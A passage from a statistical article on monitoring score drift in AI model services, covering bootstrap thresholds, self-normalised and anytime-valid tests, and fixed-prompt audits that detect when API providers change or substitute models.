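5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 2,000 times and sort the values of D*. The 1,900th is the 5% threshold.
6. Raise an alarm if D exceeds it.

D* subtracts each original from its own resample, so a real difference between Fₘ and Gₙ cancels out. Doukhan and colleagues justify the same subtraction for two independent series.

Take a log with five users in each sample and two scores per user.

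| Reference user | Scores | Window user | Scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90, 0.92 | P | 0.30, 0.34 |
| B | 0.70, 0.74 | Q | 0.42, 0.48 |
| C | 0.80, 0.83 | R | 0.51, 0.57 |
| D | 0.60, 0.66 | S | 0.72, 0.78 |
| E | 0.86, 0.88 | T | 0.87, 0.93 |

The observed distance is 0.6, because six of the ten window scores and none of the reference scores are at most 0.57. Suppose the first draw picks A, B, C, C and E from the reference sample and P, P, R, S and T from the window. Their distribution functions compare as follows.

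| x | Fₘ | F*ₘ | Gₙ | G*ₙ | Gap between the resamples | Centred gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.34 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| 0.57 | 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 |
| 0.66 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| 0.78 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| 0.88 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 |

No other x gives a larger value in the last two columns, so this draw contributes D* = 0.2. An operator who forgot to centre would record 0.6, as large as the observed distance. Over many draws, that mistake would hide the drift. This example uses five users only to show the arithmetic, and a reliable threshold would need far more.

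In the running example with ten scores per user and a correlation of 0.1, the procedure should give a threshold between about 0.056 and 0.062. The lower figure applies to smooth Gaussian dependence and the upper one to dependence that scales the whole bridge. The operator does not need to know which kind of dependence is present, because the resamples reproduce it. Resampling takes little computing time; Schessl ran 2,000 resamples of 202 conversations in a few seconds per metric.

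If the same people appear in both samples, steps 2 and 3 should become a single draw from the combined list of users. Each drawn user's reference scores go into one resample and their window scores into the other. A user who always gets low grades affects both samples alike, and separate draws would lose this correlation and make the threshold too high.

The operator also has to choose how to group the data. Grouping by user is safer than grouping by conversation, but it can still be wrong, as in Kireyev's GPT-4o data, where shared prompts mattered more. Merging all users who share a template into one group solves this, unless a popular template puts most of the traffic in that group.

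A permutation test that reshuffles whole users between the two samples would be exact if the users were exchangeable. They usually aren't, because the reference sample covers ten days and the window covers one, so a regular user has more scores in the reference sample.

Daily testing requires a higher percentile. At the Bonferroni level of 0.17% for 30 midnight tests, only about three of 2,000 resampled distances lie beyond the threshold. With 50,000 resamples, about 83 would. More resamples reduce the random error from resampling but not the error in the estimated dependence.

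### Self-normalised tests

All these methods require a choice of block length or grouping. *Self-normalised* tests avoid that choice by dividing the error by a quantity that dependence inflates equally. For a single value x and a known reference distribution F, the statistic is

n(Fₙ(x) − F(x))² / [n⁻² Σ k²(Fₖ(x) − Fₙ(x))²], summed over k = 1, …, n,

where Fₖ uses only the first k scores. The denominator measures how much the running estimate wandered before it reached its final value. If short-range dependence multiplies the variance of the error by V, it multiplies the denominator by V as well, and V cancels. The denominator remains random however large the sample, so the thresholds come from a special table that allows for this.

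*Hypothesis Testing for a Functional Parameter via Self-normalization* (Zhang and Shao, 2026) shows that taking the largest ratio over all x does not work. V cancels at each point, but the largest ratio also depends on how the errors at different points move together, which still varies with the dependence. Zhang and Shao propose splitting the sample in time and using the first part to estimate the difference between the two distribution functions at every x. The test then measures how far the later scores deviate in the same direction, which reduces the curve to one number at each moment, and self-normalises that sequence. The threshold is then the same for every score distribution and every kind of short-range dependence. In their simulations, the false alarm rates tended to be accurate and the split point made little difference.

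Zhang and Shao also give a version that requires neither a known change time nor a known reference distribution. It estimates the direction of the change from the beginning and end of the record, then searches for the change in between. To test a window of 1,000 scores after 10,000 reference scores, the operator would have to set aside less than 9% of the record at each end. The method assumes that dependence between scores lasts for only a small part of the record. A user who returns throughout the day violates this assumption within a one-day window.

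*Two-Sample and Change-Point Inference for Non-Euclidean Valued Time Series* (2023) applies self-normalisation directly to two dependent samples, but compares only their averages and variances, so the method would miss a change in shape that preserves both.

### Few users, long memory and changing dependence

The precision of a dependence estimate depends on the number of independent groups. For k users with equally many scores, the relative error of an estimated variance is roughly √(2/k). With 100 users it is 14%, which moves the threshold by about 7%. With ten users it is 45%, and the threshold can easily be a fifth too low or too high. The cluster bootstrap also underestimates the variance, giving about (k − 1)/k of the true value. With Schessl's five users, it could produce only 126 different resamples.

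Having many users doesn't help if a few of them send a large share of the requests. In the earlier example of an agent that sends a fifth of a day's requests from one template, about 37% of resamples leave the agent out, and others include it two or three times. The resamples show how much the agent's presence matters, but not what scores a different template would have produced, because the log contains only one.

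Dependence that lasts longer than a block or links many users causes a similar problem. If a news story shapes a whole day's questions, a one-day window contains a single instance of it, and every resample of that day's users includes its effect, as if the story were permanent. The operator can instead measure the distance between the reference sample and each of many earlier days without known changes, then use the 95th percentile of those distances as the threshold. This captures everything that varies from day to day. However, with 100 such days, the threshold depends on only the five or six largest distances.

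Under long-range dependence, even the usual √n scaling is wrong. *Change-point tests under local alternatives for long-range dependent processes* lists three possible remedies: self-normalisation, estimating how slowly the correlations decay, and specially designed bootstraps.

The dependence can also change after the operator has estimated it. Heinrichs and Mies (2026), in *Self-normalised change point tests that remain pivotal under non-stationarity*, measured how tests for a change in the mean behave when the variability of a series changes but its mean stays constant. An operator could apply such tests to the share of scores below a chosen grade. The table shows their false alarm rates at a nominal 5% level for 500 autocorrelated observations. In the mild case, the standard deviation triples gradually. In the extreme case, nearly all the variation occurs at the end of the series.

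| Test | Constant | Mild change | Extreme change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct estimate of the variance | 17.2% | 12.1% | 82.6% |
| Bootstrap with random multipliers | 6.1% | 7.6% | 23.9% |
| Earlier self-normalised test | 9.2% | 15.1% | 53.9% |
| Heinrichs and Mies's test | 0.0% | 0.0% | 2.4% |

Their own test treats a change in variability as a change in the speed at which time passes. It compares how well a constant mean and a mean that jumps fit the running total of the data, and takes its threshold from a bound that does not depend on how that speed varies. The test very rarely raises false alarms in ordinary conditions, but it still detected a large jump in at least 96% of simulated series with 200 or more observations. With 100 observations and the extreme change in variability, it raised a false alarm 95% of the time. *Self-Normalization for CUSUM-based Change Detection in Locally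 Stationary Time Series* (2025) allows for changing dependence in another way, by following the running total both within short blocks and over the whole record. In Heinrichs and Mies's simulations, a test of this kind also rarely raised false alarms, but it detected the jump only 8% of the time with 200 independent observations of constant variance.

In live traffic, dependence can change when a new customer connects an agent. Suppose the operator set the threshold at 0.062 when the variance inflation was 1.9, and the agent raises the inflation to 11 in the window. The threshold would now have to be about 0.10 if the agent's requests dominate the error, and 0.14 if they scale the whole bridge. Recomputing the threshold every day from the new window accounts for the agent, but only imprecisely because the agent is a single group. Daily recomputation also lets an update affect the threshold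 used to test it. If the update makes each user's answers more alike as well as worse, the threshold rises along with the gap.

With resampling, the threshold is no longer distribution-free. It is calibrated to the dependence in particular data, so it can be wrong if the judge, the users or the mix of agents changes. As with tied scores, an outside auditor can commit in advance only to the procedure for setting the threshold, which here consists of the grouping, the number of resamples and the percentile. The auditor must also trust the operator's user identifiers.

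## Bands that hold under any dependence

The corrections described so far all need an estimate of the dependence, which an operator with few users or missing identifiers may not be able to obtain. Another family of bands makes no assumption about how the scores are related. These bands contain the average of the distributions from which the scores came, each taken at the moment its score arrived, rather than the long-run distribution F.

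### A target that moves with the data

For the ith score, let

Fᵢ(v) = P(Xᵢ ≤ v | X₁, …, Xᵢ₋₁)

be the probability, given all earlier scores, that it is at most v. After a run of low grades from one user, for example, Fᵢ(0.5) may be well above its usual value. The target after t scores is the running average

F̄ₜ(v) = (1/t) Σ Fᵢ(v), summed over i = 1, …, t.

If the scores are independent with distribution F, every Fᵢ equals F, and so does F̄ₜ.

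Dependence causes no difficulty at a single value v chosen in advance. Given the past, the deviation 1{Xᵢ ≤ v} − Fᵢ(v) has mean zero. Such deviations are called *martingale differences*, and they are uncorrelated. If F̂ₜ is the empirical distribution function of the first t scores, the variance of F̂ₜ(v) − F̄ₜ(v) is therefore at most 1/(4t), as under independence. The betting argument behind the time-uniform bands still works with Fᵢ(v) in place of a fixed p in each bet, and Ville's inequality then gives the same half-width as before, ln(40)/(λt) + λ/8.

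The hard part is covering all values of v at once. With independent scores, one can control the error at a modest number of quantiles of F and extend the bounds to the values between them, because distribution functions never decrease. Mineiro and Howard (2023) explain in *Time-Uniform Confidence Bands for the CDF under Nonstationarity* that this fails here because the quantiles of F̄ₜ move as the data arrive, so one cannot choose in advance the values at which to place the bets.

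### A stream that defeats the empirical curve

No method can solve this problem completely. Rakhlin and Sridharan, in *On Martingale Extensions of Vapnik–Chervonenkis Theory with Applications to Online Learning*, describe a stream of scores whose empirical curve never approaches its target. The stream starts with the range from 0 to 1 and halves it at each step, as in a binary search. A coin toss decides whether the next score is the lower end of the current range or its midpoint. If the score is the midpoint, the upper half becomes the new range, and otherwise the lower half does. The table gives the conditional probability of a score of at most 0.625 at each of four tosses.

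| Step | Range | Possible scores | Score drawn | Fᵢ(0.625) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 to 1 | 0 or 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.5 to 1 | 0.5 or 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.5 to 0.75 | 0.5 or 0.625 | 0.625 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.625 to 0.75 | 0.625 or 0.6875 | 0.625 | 0.5 |

All four scores are at most 0.625, so the empirical distribution function is 1 there, while the target is only 0.75. More tosses do not close the gap. Every score lies at or below the current range, and every rejected midpoint lies above it. The ranges shrink towards a single point v*, where the empirical curve is always 1 and the target stays near 0.75. (Rakhlin and Sridharan give the expected gap as 1/2, but a direct count gives 1/4.) The error vanishes at any value chosen beforehand, but v* cannot be chosen beforehand because it depends on every future toss.

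The *Littlestone dimension* measures how long such a search can continue. It is the depth of the deepest complete binary tree of values in which every path of left and right turns agrees with some threshold. On the real line there is always another value between any two, so thresholds have infinite Littlestone dimension. Dawid and Tewari (2020), in *On Learnability under General Stochastic Processes*, contrast this with the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, the corresponding measure for independent data, which is 1 for thresholds.

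Rakhlin, Sridharan and Tewari (2013), in *Sequential Complexities and Uniform Martingale Laws of Large Numbers*, established when the averages of a class of functions converge uniformly to the averages of their conditional expectations under every kind of dependence. For functions that take only the values 0 and 1, this happens exactly when the class has finite Littlestone dimension. Threshold functions on the real line have infinite Littlestone dimension, so uniform convergence fails for them. The limit theorems for mixing scores still hold because they restrict the dependence and compare the empirical curve with one fixed F.

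Each round of the search needs scores with one more binary digit. Ben-Eliezer and Yogev (2019), in *The Adversarial Robustness of Sampling*, study a similar attack on random samples from a stream and call it "theoretical only" for this reason. They show that when the scores can take only finitely many values, the sample size needed for protection grows with the logarithm of the number of sets whose shares the sample must reproduce. Similarly, if a judge's grades have three decimals, a drift monitor has only 1,000 thresholds to cover. The search then ends after about ten rounds, and the operator can apply the single-value bound at each threshold with a thousandth of the permitted error probability.

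### A grid fixed in advance

Mineiro and Howard's band was the first for F̄ₜ that holds at all times and all values. For scores between 0 and 1, they use increasingly fine grids. Level d has 2ᵈ evenly spaced points, and each point receives a share α/4ᵈ of the error probability α, so that all shares add up to α. On each level, the upper limit at the nearest grid point at or above v is also an upper limit at v, because F̄ₜ(v) cannot exceed F̄ₜ at a higher value. The band uses the smallest of these upper limits. Similarly, its lower limit at v is the largest of the lower limits at the nearest grid points at or below v.

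A finer level has a grid point closer to v but a smaller error probability, and so a wider bound there. The best level depends on how concentrated the scores are. If the density of the averaged distribution is at most 1/ξ, moving from v to the grid point changes F̄ₜ by at most 1/(ξ2ᵈ). Keeping this change below 0.01 requires level 7 if the scores are spread evenly over the whole scale, and level 11 if they are spread evenly over a range of 0.05. The bound at each point is about a fifth wider at level 11 than at level 7 because the error probability is smaller. If the scores are concentrated in an ever smaller range, as in the binary search, no level remains fine enough. The band is then still valid but no longer narrows, which Mineiro and Howard summarise as "always valid and sometimes trivial".

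They demonstrated the weakness with independent scores distributed uniformly between 0 and ε. The smaller ε was, the longer their band took to reach a given width. For very concentrated scores, a version of the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality did better, because it can make use of independence and doesn't depend on the scale of the scores. The grid also makes the band depend on units, so an operator who replaced a probability with its logarithm would get a different answer from the same data.

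### Cells that the scores create

Hultberg, Zachariah and Ribeiro (2026), in *Anytime Valid Confidence Bands for Distribution Functions*, remove this dependence on units by letting the scores themselves divide the line. At first the whole line is one cell. Each new score splits the cell it falls into and leaves all others unchanged. For a value v, let Nₜ(v) be the number of times that a score has split the cell containing v. A split is a right split if the score is at most v, so that v ends up in the right-hand part, and a left split otherwise. With Nᴿ right splits and Nᴸ left splits, their Theorem 4.2 states that

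F̂ₜ(v) − Nᴿ/t − ρ ≤ F̄ₜ(v) ≤ F̂ₜ(v) + Nᴸ/t + ρ, where ρ = λ/8 + (Nₜ(v) ln 2 + ln(2/α))/(λt),

for all t and all v simultaneously, with probability at least 1 − α and under any dependence. Without splits, this is the earlier bound for a single value.

The two extra terms come from the betting argument. To bet on every v, a gambler can place one bet per cell, because all values in a cell have had the same history. When a score lands inside a cell, the outcome differs for the values on either side of it, so the gambler splits the cell there and divides its wealth equally between the two parts. After N splits, the wealth in the part containing v has fallen by a factor of 2ᴺ, which adds N ln 2 to the bound. The scores that caused the splits lay above some values in the old cell and below others, so the band counts them in the least favourable way, which adds Nᴿ/t on one side and Nᴸ/t on the other.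 The gambler's total wealth over all cells is still a supermartingale, so one application of Ville's inequality covers every v.

Hultberg and colleagues illustrate the cells with the scores 3, 1 and 5, in that order. For v = 4, the first score, 3, splits the line into the values below 3 and those from 3 upwards, which is a right split. The second, 1, falls outside v's cell and leaves it unchanged. The third, 5, cuts the cell down to the values from 3 to 5, which is a left split. So N₃(4) = 2, with one split of each kind. Two of the three scores are at most 4, so the limits are 2/3 − 1/3 − ρ and 2/3 + 1/3 + ρ. Even with the best λ, ρ is 0.92 at the 95% level, so after three scores the band extends from below 0 to above 1 and gives no information.

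The number of splits at a value depends on the order in which scores arrive. The sequence 3, 1, 5 splits the cell of every value twice, whereas 1, 3, 5 splits it once for values below 1 and three times for values from 3 upwards. If scores kept rising, each would split the topmost cell, so Nₜ would equal t there. The half-width would then exceed 1 for every λ, making the band vacuous in that cell. In the binary-search stream, about half of the scores split the cell containing v*, so the band at v* stays wide however long the stream runs.

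When scores arrive in random order, as independent ones do, splits are rare. The number of splits, Nₜ(v), is the number of comparisons needed to locate v in a binary search tree built from the scores. It averages about 2 ln t − 0.85, which is 13 after 1,000 scores. With λ = 0.32, the best choice for this time and number of splits, ρ is 0.080 and the half-width is 0.086. To get a band that keeps narrowing, Hultberg and colleagues combine λ = 1, 1/2, 1/4 and so on, each with its own share of the 5%. This makes the half-width at 1,000 scores 0.098. In large samples, the most frequently split value has about 4.3 ln t splits. At 1,000 scores that would be 30 splits, with a half-width of 0.13.

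The next table compares three 95% bands that hold at all times. The second column gives Howard and Ramdas's band for independent scores. The third column uses 13, 20 and 25 splits, which are the average numbers for random order. The last column applies the single-value bound at 1,000 thresholds, with the same set of λ values.

| Scores so far | Independent scores only | Any dependence, cells split by scores | Any dependence, three-decimal grades |
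|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.086 | 0.098 | 0.084 |
| 30,000 | 0.016 | 0.019 | 0.015 |
| 365,000 | 0.0046 | 0.0061 | 0.0045 |

For grades with three decimals, the simple method therefore gives a band as narrow as the one for independent scores, and no order of arrival can make it vacuous. The new band is more useful for log probabilities and other scores without a natural grid. For independent data, its width shrinks like √(ln t / t), slightly more slowly than √(ln ln t / t), the rate of the best bands that assume independence. Hultberg and colleagues leave open whether any band valid under arbitrary dependence can match that rate.

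They also prove a version that is narrower in the tails. Suppose 1% of 1,000 scores lie at or below some grade, which has had three right and seven left splits. The first version gives an upper limit of 0.10 for the target, and the second gives 0.044. Clerico, Flynn and Rebeschini (2025) obtained bands that adapt to the variance in a similar way in *Uniform mean estimation for monotonic processes*, but only for independent data.

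Hultberg and colleagues compared the refined band with Mineiro and Howard's experimentally. Their first comparison used 10,000 independent scores from beta distributions, one moderately spread out and the other concentrated near zero. Mineiro and Howard's band was wider for the concentrated scores, while the refined band had the same width at each quantile for both data sets. This was guaranteed, because both data sets were generated from the same random numbers and the refined band depends only on the order of the scores. A second comparison, which stretched a uniform distribution over different ranges, gave the same result.

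A third experiment used dependent scores from a Pólya urn, in which each score above 0.5 makes later high scores more likely and each score of 0.5 or below makes later low scores more likely. It compared the two methods' bands after 1,000 scores in two runs, one that drifted towards 0 and one that drifted towards 1. Each setting shows only one or two runs, so the experiments compare the bands' widths but do not measure how often the bands fail, and the evidence that the bands are valid is the proof.

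The same construction works for outputs with several scores. With a grade and a length, for instance, the cells become rectangles, and each cut in one direction adds another ln 2. The band remains valid however the scores are related. When operators have only some answers graded, another version weights each graded answer by one divided by its probability of selection. These probabilities must be known, but they may depend on earlier results.

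### What a crossing proves

Suppose that the operator knows the reference distribution F and raises an alarm when F leaves the band around F̂ₜ at some value. With probability at least 95%, the band contains F̄ₜ at all times, so an alarm is evidence that F̄ₜ differs from F. The alarm therefore tests the hypothesis that every score came from F given the past:

Fᵢ = F for every i.

This hypothesis says that each score has the distribution F whatever came before it, which implies that the scores are independent draws from F. Dependence between scores therefore makes the hypothesis false, even if the assistant, the judge and the long-run distribution of scores never change. So a band that holds under any dependence does not protect against false alarms caused by dependence. For testing this hypothesis, it has no advantage over the band for independent scores, which is equally valid when the hypothesis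 is true and somewhat narrower for scores without a natural grid.

Suppose two customers take turns using the assistant, each for about ten days at a time, and each accounts for half of the traffic in the long run. The first customer's grades are always below the median of F, and the second's are always above it. In a particular month, the first customer might be active on 18 of 30 days. It is nearly always clear from the recent scores whose turn it is, so Fᵢ at the median is close to 1 on those 18 days and close to 0 on the other 12, and F̄ₜ is about 0.6. The band, roughly 0.6 ± 0.02, correctly contains this value but excludes the long-run 0.5, so the alarm goes off although nothing has changed.

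The total error has two parts:

F̂ₜ(v) − F(v) = [F̂ₜ(v) − F̄ₜ(v)] + [F̄ₜ(v) − F(v)].

The band limits only the first. In the earlier series in which each score repeats the previous one with probability r and is otherwise a fresh draw from F, the conditional distribution is

Fᵢ(v) = r·1{Xᵢ₋₁ ≤ v} + (1 − r)F(v).

Averaged over i, the first part makes up about a fraction 1 − r of the total error, and the fluctuation of F̄ₜ makes up the rest. The first part is therefore about half of the error when r is 0.5 and about 1% when r is 0.99.

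The band is wide enough to tolerate some dependence. With r = 0.5 and a single check after 1,000 scores, it raises a false alarm less than 1% of the time, compared with 57% for the textbook threshold. But any threshold of about 0.1 would do the same. With r = 0.99, the 1,000 scores contain only about 11 different values, and a false alarm is almost certain.

*Comparing Sequential Forecasters* (2021) distinguishes a strong null hypothesis, that one forecaster is no better than another at any time step, from a weak one, that it is no better on average. Rejecting the strong hypothesis shows only that the first forecaster was better at some step, even if the second was generally better. In drift monitoring, rejecting "Fᵢ = F for every i" likewise shows only that the conditional distribution differed from F at some step, which a single persistent user can cause. Testing whether the average F̄ₜ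 equals F does not avoid this problem if the equality must hold after every score, because each Fᵢ must then equal F too.

### When the moving target is the right one

The hypothesis "Fᵢ = F for every i" is right when the operator controls the process and knows that, without drift, each score would be a fresh draw from F. An alarm then means that the process has changed, and a narrower band for independent scores is enough to detect the change. In live traffic, users make the hypothesis false from the start.

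For live traffic, F̄ₜ is the right target when the question concerns the people the assistant served, for whatever reason they came. Suppose an operator has promised an auditor that the probability of a grade below 0.2, averaged over all answers so far, will never exceed 5%. The single-value bound is enough to check this promise under any dependence, because the value 0.2 was fixed in advance. With λ chosen for 30,000 scores, an observed share of 5.8% would give a lower limit of 5.1% and prove a breach at the 95% level. If the operator had instead promised that at most 5% of the actual answers would get such grades, the auditor could simply count them.

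The conditioning can include more than earlier scores without changing the formula for the band. If "the past" contains the prompt and the conversation up to the answer, Fᵢ describes how the assistant and judge behave on that request, and F̄ₜ is their average behaviour on the requests they received. This makes F̄ₜ easier to interpret, but it still changes when users ask harder questions.

An operator can compare two periods by giving each its own band. If there are 10,000 reference scores and a window of 1,000, both in random order, and the 5% error probability is split equally between the bands, a gap of about 0.13 shows that the averaged conditional distributions differed. With three-decimal grades, a gap of 0.11 is enough. Both thresholds are far above the textbook value of 0.045, so an update that opens a gap of 0.12 could go undetected on its first full day. A change of users could also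 set off an alarm.

F̄ₜ is the wrong target for judging whether the assistant has changed while its users come and go. The operator then needs either a different source of scores or an estimate of how much F̄ₜ normally varies, which the resampling methods provide when the data contain enough independent users. Sometimes there is no stable distribution to return to. Dawid and Tewari cite earlier work showing that, when dependence fades too slowly or not at all, estimates can settle on a random limit. In the Pólya urn, for example, early chance decides whether the scores end up near 0 or near 1. A longer record of one run cannot show what the scores would have looked like in a run that went the other way.

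## Sending fixed test prompts instead of watching live traffic

Users cause much of the dependence in live scores by returning, retrying refused requests and steering conversations, and their requests change over time even when the assistant stays the same. An operator or outside auditor can avoid both problems by choosing a fixed set of test prompts, sending each one in fresh sessions, and comparing the responses with those from an earlier period. Any remaining dependence comes from the service itself, such as from batching and routing.

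### What fixing the prompts changes

Let wₚ be the share of live requests that consist of prompt p, including any earlier conversation, and let Fₚ be the distribution of scores for responses to it. The live distribution is the mixture F = Σ wₚFₚ. If primes mark a later period,

F′ − F = Σ w′ₚ(F′ₚ − Fₚ) + Σ (w′ₚ − wₚ)Fₚ, summed over all prompts p.

The first sum is the change in the assistant's responses, and the second is the change in traffic. Live scores measure only the total of the two. With fixed prompts the weights never change, so the second sum is zero, but the operator learns F′ₚ − Fₚ only for the prompts in the set.

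The textbook Kolmogorov–Smirnov threshold is too high for this design. If the operator pools n scores, one for each of n prompts, the variance of their empirical distribution function at x is

[F(x)(1 − F(x)) − Var(Fₚ(x))]/n,

where F is now the average over the test prompts and Var(Fₚ(x)) is the variance from prompt to prompt. Some prompts nearly always get low scores and others high ones, but every sample contains the same prompts, so these differences no longer add to the error. Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, tried such a pooled test at the 5% level on three models, each running on two types of graphics card. It rejected in at most 0.4% of trials.

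### Permutation and rank tests

A permutation test that reshuffles responses separately for each prompt avoids this problem. The operator computes a distance between the old and new responses to each prompt and adds up these distances. The operator then randomly reassigns each prompt's responses to "old" and "new" groups of the original sizes and recomputes the total, repeating this many times. The p-value is the share of arrangements, including the observed one, whose total is at least as large as the observed total. Without the observed arrangement, the p-value could be zero. For 30 daily tests with a total false alarm probability of 5%, the operator needs at least 599 reshuffles per test.

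One response per prompt in each period is enough for a paired test. Suppose the assistant refuses 70 of 1,000 prompts in both periods, 30 only in the first and 60 only in the second. If nothing has changed, each of the 90 prompts with different outcomes was equally likely to be refused in either period. A split at least as uneven as 60 to 30 then has a probability of about 0.2%. A test that ignored the pairing would compare 100 refusals with 130 and give a p-value of about 4%.

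A rank test finds where a new response ranks among many reference responses to the same prompt. If nothing has changed, every rank is equally likely.

When nothing has changed, both kinds of test need responses to the same prompt to be exchangeable across the two periods, meaning that their order carries no information. This condition is weaker than independence because it allows correlation that is equal between all pairs. The tests fail when responses from the same period resemble one another more than responses from different periods, even though nothing has changed.

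Suppose 50 answers to a prompt are collected within a few minutes, and any two have a correlation of 0.02 because they share the same server load. The proportion matching a particular answer then has 1.98 times the variance it would have if the answers were independent. A nominal 5% test comparing this proportion with a large reference sample from many different times has a false alarm rate of about 16%. Conditions may also differ over longer intervals. Tschisgale and Wulff found only weak evidence of daily and weekly rhythms, but they cite an earlier study in which the scores of a model's physics solutions differed significantly after six weeks.

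Spreading the requests over whole days and weeks reduces the problem. A stricter remedy is to treat each test run as a single observation. With 20 runs from the accepted period and one new run, the operator computes how far each of the 21 is from the other 20 combined. If the runs are exchangeable, the new one has a 1 in 21 (4.8%) chance of being the farthest from the rest, however strongly the responses within a run depend on one another.

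### Four tests for model services

Four recent tests differ in what they send and what they compare.

| Test | New responses per test | Reference | What the auditor needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log probabilities | 10 to one prompt | 10 earlier responses | Log probabilities from the service |
| Ranks | 1 to each of 100 prompts | 100 responses per prompt from a local copy | The model's weights |
| Border inputs | 3 to each of 5 prompts | 50 earlier responses per prompt | Text only |
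| Multiple choice | 50 to each of 5 prompts | 1,000 responses per prompt from a trusted source | Text only |

Chauvin and colleagues developed the first. It sends the letter "x", requests a single token, and records the log probabilities of the 5 to 20 likeliest candidates. For each candidate, it takes the absolute difference between the average log probability in the old and new responses, then averages these differences over all candidates. A permutation test gives the p-value. On the gateway OpenRouter, 23% of reachable endpoints returned log probabilities. (An endpoint is one model at one provider.)

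The log-probability test's sensitivity was measured on 58 variants of each of five small open models, made by fine-tuning the models, removing weights or adding random noise. The measure was the area under the curve, which is the probability that a comparison with a changed model gives a larger statistic than one with an unchanged model. The log-probability test reached 0.915, compared with 0.878 for a set of 100 algebra questions and 0.670 for an older test that compares whole responses character by character.

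The confidence intervals of the first two overlap, but the log-probability test was better at detecting small changes. It reached an area of 0.9 when about 0.1% of a model's weights were missing, while the algebra questions reached it at about 6%. At GPT-4.1's prices, hourly monitoring would cost $0.14 a year with the log-probability test, $332 with the algebra questions and $146 with the older test. These prices are for one response per prompt each hour, so collecting a new sample of ten takes ten hours.

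Zhu and colleagues' rank test checks whether a provider really serves the open model it advertises. The auditor runs a trusted copy, so the comparison is with that copy rather than with an earlier period. At each position in a response, the copy orders all possible tokens from likeliest to least likely. The response's score is the average logarithm of its tokens' places in these orders. For each prompt, the auditor computes

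r = (reference scores below the new one + U × reference scores equal to it)/100,

where U is a random number between 0 and 1 that breaks ties. If the two models are the same, r is approximately uniform for every prompt, however much the prompts differ. The test sorts the n values of r and computes the Cramér–von Mises statistic,

ω² = 1/(12n) + Σ (r₍ᵢ₎ − (2i − 1)/(2n))², summed over i = 1, …, n.

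In large samples, ω² behaves like the integral of B(u)² from 0 to 1, where B is a Brownian bridge. This integral exceeds 0.461 in 5% of cases, which gives a distribution-free threshold. Using fresh sessions makes independence between prompts much more plausible than in live traffic.

Zhu and colleagues tested cases in which a provider diverts some requests to another model, and averaged the test's power over all possible shares of diverted requests. Average power was 0.86 to 0.90 when a hidden system prompt removed the model's restrictions, and 0.39 to 0.64 for versions that store each weight in four bits. With eight bits, it was about 0.05 for two of the three models, roughly equal to the nominal false alarm rate.

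In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) look for *border inputs*, prompts for which the most likely next tokens are tied. At temperature zero, a model should always pick the most likely next token. If two tokens tie, a tiny change in the weights can break the tie, and one of the two answers disappears. Chauvin and colleagues prove that, as the temperature approaches zero, the signal-to-noise ratio grows without limit for border inputs but falls to zero for prompts with a single most likely token.

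The search for border inputs sends many short prompts three times each and keeps those whose answers vary between repeats. It found at least one border input on about three quarters of 131 commercial endpoints. On variants of nine open models, the test reached an area under the curve of 0.9, with hourly checks costing $2.20 a year. The best earlier text-only method reached 0.61 at the same price.

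The fourth test is for relays, companies that resell access to other companies' models. Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, ask the model to pick an item from a short list of, for example, letters, numbers or colours. Models favour different items even when asked to choose at random. For each of five prompts, a chi-squared test compares the relay's answers with those of a trusted endpoint. The Cauchy combination test then merges the five p-values into

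T = (1/5) Σ tan(π(1/2 − pⱼ)), summed over j = 1, …, 5.

The combined p-value is 1/2 − arctan(T)/π. A very small pⱼ makes its term in T very large, so a single prompt that distinguishes the two models can be enough to detect the difference.

Miao and colleagues tested all 240 possible substitutions among 16 current models. For the four models they analysed in detail, more than 99.5% of decisions were correct with 250 requests, and each audit cost 0.3 to 4.8 cents. Replacing a whole model is much easier to detect than the small changes in the log-probability study.

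### How often the tests raise false alarms

The area under the curve depends only on how well a statistic separates changed from unchanged models, so it does not measure the false alarm rate at any particular threshold. The log-probability benchmark also drew the responses for each comparison at random from 10,000 stored per model and prompt, which removed any effect of order and made the samples from an unchanged model exchangeable. The benchmark therefore provides no evidence about calibration on hourly data, where load may differ from one day to the next.

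Chauvin and colleagues queried 189 live endpoints hourly for more than four months and, each hour, compared the latest 24 responses with the 24 before them. Instead of using the permutation p-value, they raised an alarm only if the statistic was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average over 100 values.

This rule is meant to ignore small shifts and avoid false alarms on erratic endpoints, but its false alarm rate is unknown. A normally distributed statistic would practically never rise 12 standard deviations above its mean. The records total 42.8 years of monitoring, or about 375,000 hourly comparisons. Even if the responses had been exchangeable, a test at the 5% level would have raised nearly 19,000 false alarms.

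The rule produced 37 alarms, 34 of them on open-weight models. Chauvin and colleagues asked some providers about earlier suspected changes. Two did not reply and two declined to give details, though one of the latter said it made changes regularly. The number of false alarms is therefore unknown. The rule can also miss gradual drift, because it compares each day only with the one before.

When the same model ran on two types of graphics card, the rank test raised false alarms in 5.8%, 6.0% and 9.4% of trials, against a nominal 5%. With 500 trials behind each rate, chance could explain the first two but is very unlikely to explain the third. The character-by-character test rejected in 8.4% to 14.2% of trials, although its permutation test would be exact if the responses were exchangeable. Small real differences between the cards may explain part of the excess. Zhu and colleagues still count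 all these cases as correct, because they treat two models as different only when the test rejects in more than half of the trials.

For border inputs, the simplest rule raises an alarm when an answer appears in one sample but not in the other. If k answers are equally likely and nothing has changed, the false alarm rate is at most

k(1 − 1/k)^n₁ + k(1 − 1/k)^n₂

for n₁ old and n₂ new responses. With two answers and 50 old responses, this rule would almost never miss a collapse to one answer. But three new responses agree by chance 25% of the time, so with five prompts a false alarm would be more likely than not. Eight new responses per prompt would bring the overall rate below 4%.

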